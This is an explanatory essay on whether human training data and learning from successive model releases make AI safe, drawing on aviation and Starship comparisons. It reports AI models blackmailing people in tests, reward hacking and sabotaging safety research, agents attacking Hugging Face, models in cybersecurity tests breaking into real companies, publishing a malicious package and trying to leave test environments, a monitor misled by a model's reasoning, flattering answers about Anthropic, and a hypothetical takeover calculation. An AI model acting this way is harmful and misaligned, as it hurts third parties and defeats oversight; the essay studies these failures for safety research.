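| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first remedy was to train the model on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in situations very like the tests. This helped surprisingly little, and the model still misbehaved about two-thirds as often as before. Examples in which the AI also gave good reasons worked far better. Training on advice about dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the dilemmas were always faced by a person rather than the AI.

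The quality of the advice mattered. Claude wrote the advice, then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this revision, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

They also changed the model's predictions about how AI characters behave. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the models continued to get better.

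The results are encouraging for the human-data argument. Three million tokens, roughly a millionth of the trillions of words used in pretraining, were enough to remove nearly all the misbehaviour in these tests. The model must already have had most of what it needed to behave well.

But the cause of the blackmail counts against the idea that training on human data makes models behave well by default. The model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and behaved badly, probably because people have written so many stories about dangerous AI. Fixing this took careful, specific work, and the obvious approach mostly failed. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

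### Good behaviour that stays where developers put it

A model can pass a safety test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Developers who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

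In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from the same company seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that carried over to new situations, and found a few after a more obvious one failed to. Lindsey, whose team investigates the failures, was judging how such efforts usually go.

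OpenAI got disappointing results from documents like those that had worked for Anthropic. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training an OpenAI model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its post-training. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, the kind of document made little difference.

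The later training may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's was meant to improve reasoning. The companies also used different models, documents and tests, so the cause is uncertain. The OpenAI result weakens the case that good stories will produce good agents, but it also makes the bad stories slightly less worrying.

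Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a case in which early documents did have a lasting effect. They trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. The effect of the same examples of good behaviour can therefore depend on what a model has learned before.

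Removing unwanted traits can be as hard as spreading good ones. Models often learn from answers written by another model, the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of Google's Gemini, including a tendency to blackmail in the same contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the tendency, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Something in the original teacher's answers passed the tendency on, but the researchers couldn't identify it.

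This weakens Pope's assumption that AI systems will resemble people because their data comes mostly from people. A language model also wrote the advice and stories that improved Claude. Such text is still derived from human writing, but it can contain patterns that no person put there.

### What more reinforcement learning does to the argument

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, while reinforcement learning teaches it to score well, whether or not any person would have acted that way. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the human-data argument depends more on how much of what the model learned in pretraining remains.

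Human data offers some protection because training can strengthen only what a model tries. Suppose a model's idea of an assistant makes it try a certain dishonest trick only once in 100 million attempts. A training run of a million attempts has about a 1% chance of including the trick, so training will probably never reinforce it. A run of a billion attempts would include it about ten times, and each success would make it more common, so the same human data might not protect a model trained for that long.

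MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model documents about cheating so that it would find the tricks quickly, so their experiment shows what happens once a model has found a trick that raises its score, not how soon an ordinary model would find one. Ordinary models do find such tricks, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for a better score, and human-like scruples failed to stop about 700 of them.

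Byrnes wrote in 2023 that almost all of Belrose and Pope's essay would be irrelevant if developers trained future AI in a sufficiently different way. Belrose denied this, saying the argument applied to any system that developers align by adjusting its network directly. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network directly, so her argument about control still applies. The argument from human data is the weaker of the two for reinforcement learning, because direct control over a network doesn't ensure that the score rewards what people want.

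Developers can use both human data and scores. They can reward honesty as well as success, and the improvement that Kutasov and colleagues saw during reinforcement learning suggests that the two can reinforce each other. Developers also need to know which rewards are making a model worse. People have mostly settled such questions by argument, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common.

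### Which outcome is the default?

Current models still fail by default, in the sense that getting them to behave well takes specific, competent work. Pretraining alone doesn't produce an assistant that reliably answers questions, let alone a safe agent. Claude blackmailed people in tests when Anthropic's safety training didn't cover its use as an agent. Another model went on to sabotage safety research after its training rewarded cheating.

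Unlike Beth's people, who tried to aim at the Moon without a theory of gravity, developers don't start from nothing. A pretrained model already contains something close to the character they want, and a small amount of well-chosen training can bring it out. But it also contains characters they don't want, which 6,000 bad examples can bring out. So a pretrained model doesn't behave well or badly by default, and a forecast has to account for what the later training rewards and which situations it covers.

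That training now usually succeeds in ordinary conversation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those a typical person would reach, though he thinks it's a close call. He is still very worried about future models.

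Success is less dependable when a model works alone on a long task or faces something its training didn't cover, and small faults appear even in conversation. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, described one such fault in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Claude gave users lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans considers today's alignment a success for existing methods, but thinks more capable systems making more important decisions will have to be far more reliable.

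## Repeated deployment: can developers learn from failures in time?

After watching agents misbehave, Anthropic learned that its safety training had neglected them, and it trained later models differently. Many people who find the engineering comparisons too gloomy expect AI to become safe in the same way. Early cars, steam boilers and aircraft killed a lot of people, but engineers didn't have to get them right the first time and made them safer by finding out why they failed. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have many chances to learn.

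Someone who makes this objection can accept that failure is the default but think that developers prevent it mostly by failing, finding out why and trying again.

### How flying became safe

Aviation is the most impressive example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide rate of airline passenger deaths per boarding.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
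| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk in the last period was about one thirty-ninth of the risk in the first. To reduce it that much, airlines, manufacturers and governments had to build a system for learning from crashes.

Learning from failures depends on careful investigation. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they thought likely, such as fire. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000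 flights, the metal cracked from fatigue, which the earlier changes had not fixed.

Airlines also have to share what they learn. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the American government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, in which pilots can report their mistakes with some protection from punishment. Regulators also ordered airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground.

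In 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak used aviation to argue that AI safety won't take care of itself. He wrote on the blog Windows on Theory that only about one modern commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, but that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, a fall of about 9% a year, or 60% in a decade. Barak thought AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

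Airlines could also judge their progress by a single outcome, whether the plane landed safely. A general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, so its developers can't judge progress by a single number. People can also be slow to act on a well-known flaw. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

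Years may be the wrong unit for this comparison, though, because AI developers could learn much more from each failure than airlines did. They can rerun a failing model thousands of times, while crash investigators have only one wreck to study. Getting companies and governments to act on the lessons would then be the slow part.

### The argument over Starship

SpaceX deliberately uses failures to speed up its work. On 20 April 2023 it launched the first complete Starship, the largest rocket ever built. Several of the 33 engines failed, the rocket began to tumble, and it blew up about four minutes after launch, yet SpaceX employees cheered. The company had said beforehand that clearing the launch pad would count as a success, and it now had flight data that no ground test could have provided.

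Critics thought the problems were avoidable. The engines had torn up the concrete under the launch pad and thrown debris over a wide area. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had written in 2020 that doing without a structure to divert the flames could turn out to be a mistake. The system for destroying the rocket if it strayed also took about 40 seconds to break it up.

Later flights mostly supported SpaceX's approach. After the company rebuilt the pad and made other changes, all 33 engines burned properly on the second flight, that November. In October 2024 the launch tower caught a returning booster. But a new version can bring failures that its predecessor had stopped having. In January and March 2025 a redesigned upper stage broke up on two flights in a row, although the earlier design had come down under control three times.

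The company could learn from the explosion without serious harm because nobody was on board, the area was clear and it could afford another rocket. The slow destruct system was more serious. Engineers can safely learn about engines by trial and error only if the parts that limit the damage already work, much as they can repair a distant probe only if its radio works.

### Why developers release AI in versions

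OpenAI has long defended gradual release. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt, and that rapid learning and careful changes were the best way to handle problems. In a March 2025 safety statement, the company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought developers should make each one safe by learning from the one before.

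The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made Altman more cautious. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He added that developers might have to control the pace to give society time "to harden around" new capabilities.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect time for learning. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects, and they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to spread more slowly than its abilities grow, because organizations take years to change how they work. They also argue that a system will have to prove reliable in minor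 tasks long before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect people and organizations to set the pace. They also think institutions need serious reform, and they want better evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development. They favour several defences, including alignment, and call resilience, society's capacity to cope when something goes wrong, the most neglected.

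These arguments work if four conditions hold: people see the failures, people survive them, the failures reveal something about the next version, and someone acts on them before that version ships. Aviation eventually met all four conditions. Anthropic's experience in 2026 provides an unusually detailed test of whether AI development meets them.

### Seeing the failures

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the results. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

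Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

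Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. The earliest break-in dated from April. The break-ins occurred in only 6 of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

The first search also missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. This went unnoticed for about seven months, during which Anthropic released several newer models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

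Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic explained in September that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. It has added such tests, but expects auditing to get harder because more capable models may recognize tests and behave better in them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

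OpenAI published its failure, and Anthropic responded by looking for failures of its own, much as happens in aviation at its best. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all four incidents might have stayed hidden for longer.

### Surviving them

All four incidents did limited damage. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic found no sign that the models had cooperated with other agents, tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It believes the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the attacks.

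Whether the next failure is as mild depends on what the model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered a group of agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worried in September that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

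The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI systems will have to earn people's trust. A configuration mistake, not a decision by anyone at Anthropic, gave the models access to real computer systems during tests meant to show what they could do before anyone relied on them. A developer can't assume that a failure will be survivable just because it happens in a test. The parts that contain a failure have to work before anyone can safely learn from it, as with Starship's destruct system.

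Resilience helps here because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves or how careful the developer is. Automated defences at PyPI limited the harm without detecting that an AI system had caused it. But the attack was fairly ordinary, and the defences might do much less against a new kind.

### Does one version teach developers about the next?

Anthropic first diagnosed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had been careless because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly claimed in their written reasoning. Six weeks later, the company withdrew this diagnosis. It now thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm.

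Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed what it saw. With stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the record were much more likely to recognize a real system.

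They also repeated the research model's run. In July, Anthropic had found it somewhat encouraging that this model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. But in most of the repeated runs it continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck. Like the Comet's engineers after the first crash, Anthropic had begun with a plausible explanation that was at least partly wrong, but it could rerun the accident without anyone getting hurt, which the engineers could not.

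The researchers then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models, shown here roughly from older to newer.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise | Tried to get out of its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
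| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to escape the test environment fell sharply, as people who favour iteration would hope. The results of the hacking exercise are less encouraging. Nobody could have predicted Mythos 5's 82% from earlier models. The newest models do much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The newest models did harm only after correctly concluding that the exercise was fake.

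Developers can also test a suspected cause directly. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its scoring. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. The result suggests that rewarding such exploits during training raises the risk of similar attacks, so developers can try to avoid rewarding them in the next model's training.

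How much developers can learn from one version depends on how similar the next one is. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI development in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying those models to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

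He is probably right about both, but if developers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they might learn equally little from today's models about systems a few years from now. They would have to keep learning from each new generation, and still do so in time.

### Acting before the next version ships

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before the incidents, and had described some in its public reports on earlier models. It had also prepared some training tasks that might have helped, in which the model faced an obstacle it couldn't legitimately get around and earned a reward only for accepting that it couldn't finish.

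Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more useful, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic released the version without the tasks, which it now considers a mistake. It no longer believes the tasks did much to cause laziness, and it thinks leaving them out probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

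A reasonable person could have made the same choice with the same evidence. But a company that sells its models will often have to weigh a clear gain in usefulness against an uncertain loss of safety. If it chooses usefulness every time, its models will get worse in ways that aren't obvious from any single decision. Anthropic says it won't accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models.

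In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

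It is hard to say how much time this gains. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic maintains it, since it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

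These estimates are about when dangerous systems will arrive. For learning from failures, it matters more whether developers fix the known faults before they start training the next model, and six weeks could make a real difference there. Six weeks is much less likely to be enough for faults that nobody has found yet, given that the January break-in went undiscovered for seven months.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what a delay means. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not occasional decisions to slow down, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

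A company that waits also risks falling behind. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. An airline that grounds a dangerous type of plane also loses money, but a regulator can make its competitors ground theirs too.

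In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside economic and social effects, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the same will be true of future systems. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably international agreement.

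### As hard as a steam engine?

The value of repeated attempts also depends on how hard the problem is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that arranges opinions about how hard AI safety is on a scale from trivial to impossible. Between those ends, in order of increasing difficulty, are building the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and solving P versus NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science.

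Olah's colleague Evan Hubinger used the graph in 2025. He wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the problem is trivial or about as hard as the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail. He worries that future models will have faults that are much harder to detect.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that people could still die even if alignment is that easy. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors improved on it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. The essay asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, in a world where a mistake would be fatal. Similarly, developers might align one AI system, build a much more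 capable one, and lose control of it because of a fault they could have fixed with a little more time.

Several readers thought this misread the graph. One said Hubinger must mean a world in which developers don't have to succeed on the first attempt. Another took Olah's scale to measure the total effort required, however people spend it. On that reading, a problem people must solve on the first attempt belongs further along the scale.

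The readers are probably right about the graph, but the essay correctly distinguishes the effort a problem takes from the chance of solving it on the first try. Suppose two people face the same task, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working. The person who can make twenty attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, while the person who gets only one has a 10% chance.

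Real steam engines were also less forgiving than the category's name suggests. People could build working engines long before they had the rules and inspections that made boilers safe. In 1905, more than two centuries after Savery's patent, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. American engineers published a national boiler code about ten years later.

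### Small steps across a threshold

If AI improves gradually, developers can test each small change before making the next. The blogger SE Gyges considers AI roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges points out that the most advanced models need so much computing power and energy that only about five companies are worth watching. He also quotes Belrose and Pope's argument that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and that this could continue indefinitely.

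In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes replies to this argument with a comparison to ever larger test bombs. Small steps don't help if one of them takes people from conditions they can test safely to conditions they can't.

A gradual increase in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the AI described earlier, which would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 91%, is released in five successive versions. Their chances of success are 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The first four versions behave well, and the fifth attempts a takeover and probably succeeds. The developers see no survivable failure that they could learn from before then.

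Current models don't calculate this carefully. Mythos 5 misread fairly clear evidence about where it was, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left plenty of traces. Systems that careless will probably fail early, while people can still recover, giving developers useful warnings. Better judgement could make a well-meaning model safer, but it could also lead a badly motivated one to wait for a better opportunity, so developers can't count on getting as many warnings from future models.

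Some evidence suggests that an older model can help to control a newer one, but the newer model's mistakes can mislead the older one too, so developers need to check for this. Anthropic tested a monitoring system, built mainly to catch sabotage, that used Opus 4.8 to review other models' actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Other monitors, which Anthropic had built to stop models from leaving their test environments, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

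### Could safety work make the failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that postponing a failure can be worse than letting it happen. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. About a metre above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so a kind bystander should refuse.

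Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that people shouldn't do safety work. They call this conclusion highly implausible but find the argument surprisingly hard to refute. The argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

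The first premise does most of the work. Suppose that without safety work AI fails at a stage where the harm is 4, and that with safety work it fails later, when the harm is 10. If failure is certain, safety work makes things worse. But if the work has a probability *p* of preventing the failure altogether, the expected harm is

10 × (1 − *p*),

which is less than 4 if *p* is above 60%. Safety work that only slightly improves the odds would still do more harm than good in this example, so their argument has some force even if failure isn't certain.

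Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work can be good enough, because it relies on people who make mistakes. Near-perfect safety requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety work usually keeps ahead of the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

They also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer, in their climbing analogy, that if chalk makes things worse on one climb, it makes things worse on every later climb too, and people may not learn fast enough to keep up. This overlooks how much a fall can change the next climb. The inquiry into the Comet, for example, made later jets safer. Their definition of failure also leaves more room for learning than their answer suggests. They count an event as a failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so developers can learn from lesser incidents, such as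 those of 2026, before the first failure occurs.

The argument is most useful for distinguishing kinds of safety work. Cappelen and colleagues mention nets, which make a fall less harmful, and handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Isolating a test from the internet works like a net, whatever the model's goals are. Removing training tasks that reward cheating is more like adding handles. A new test based on the 2026 incidents helps if developers respond to a bad result by looking for the cause, but it works like chalk if they only train the model until it passes and then build a more powerful one.
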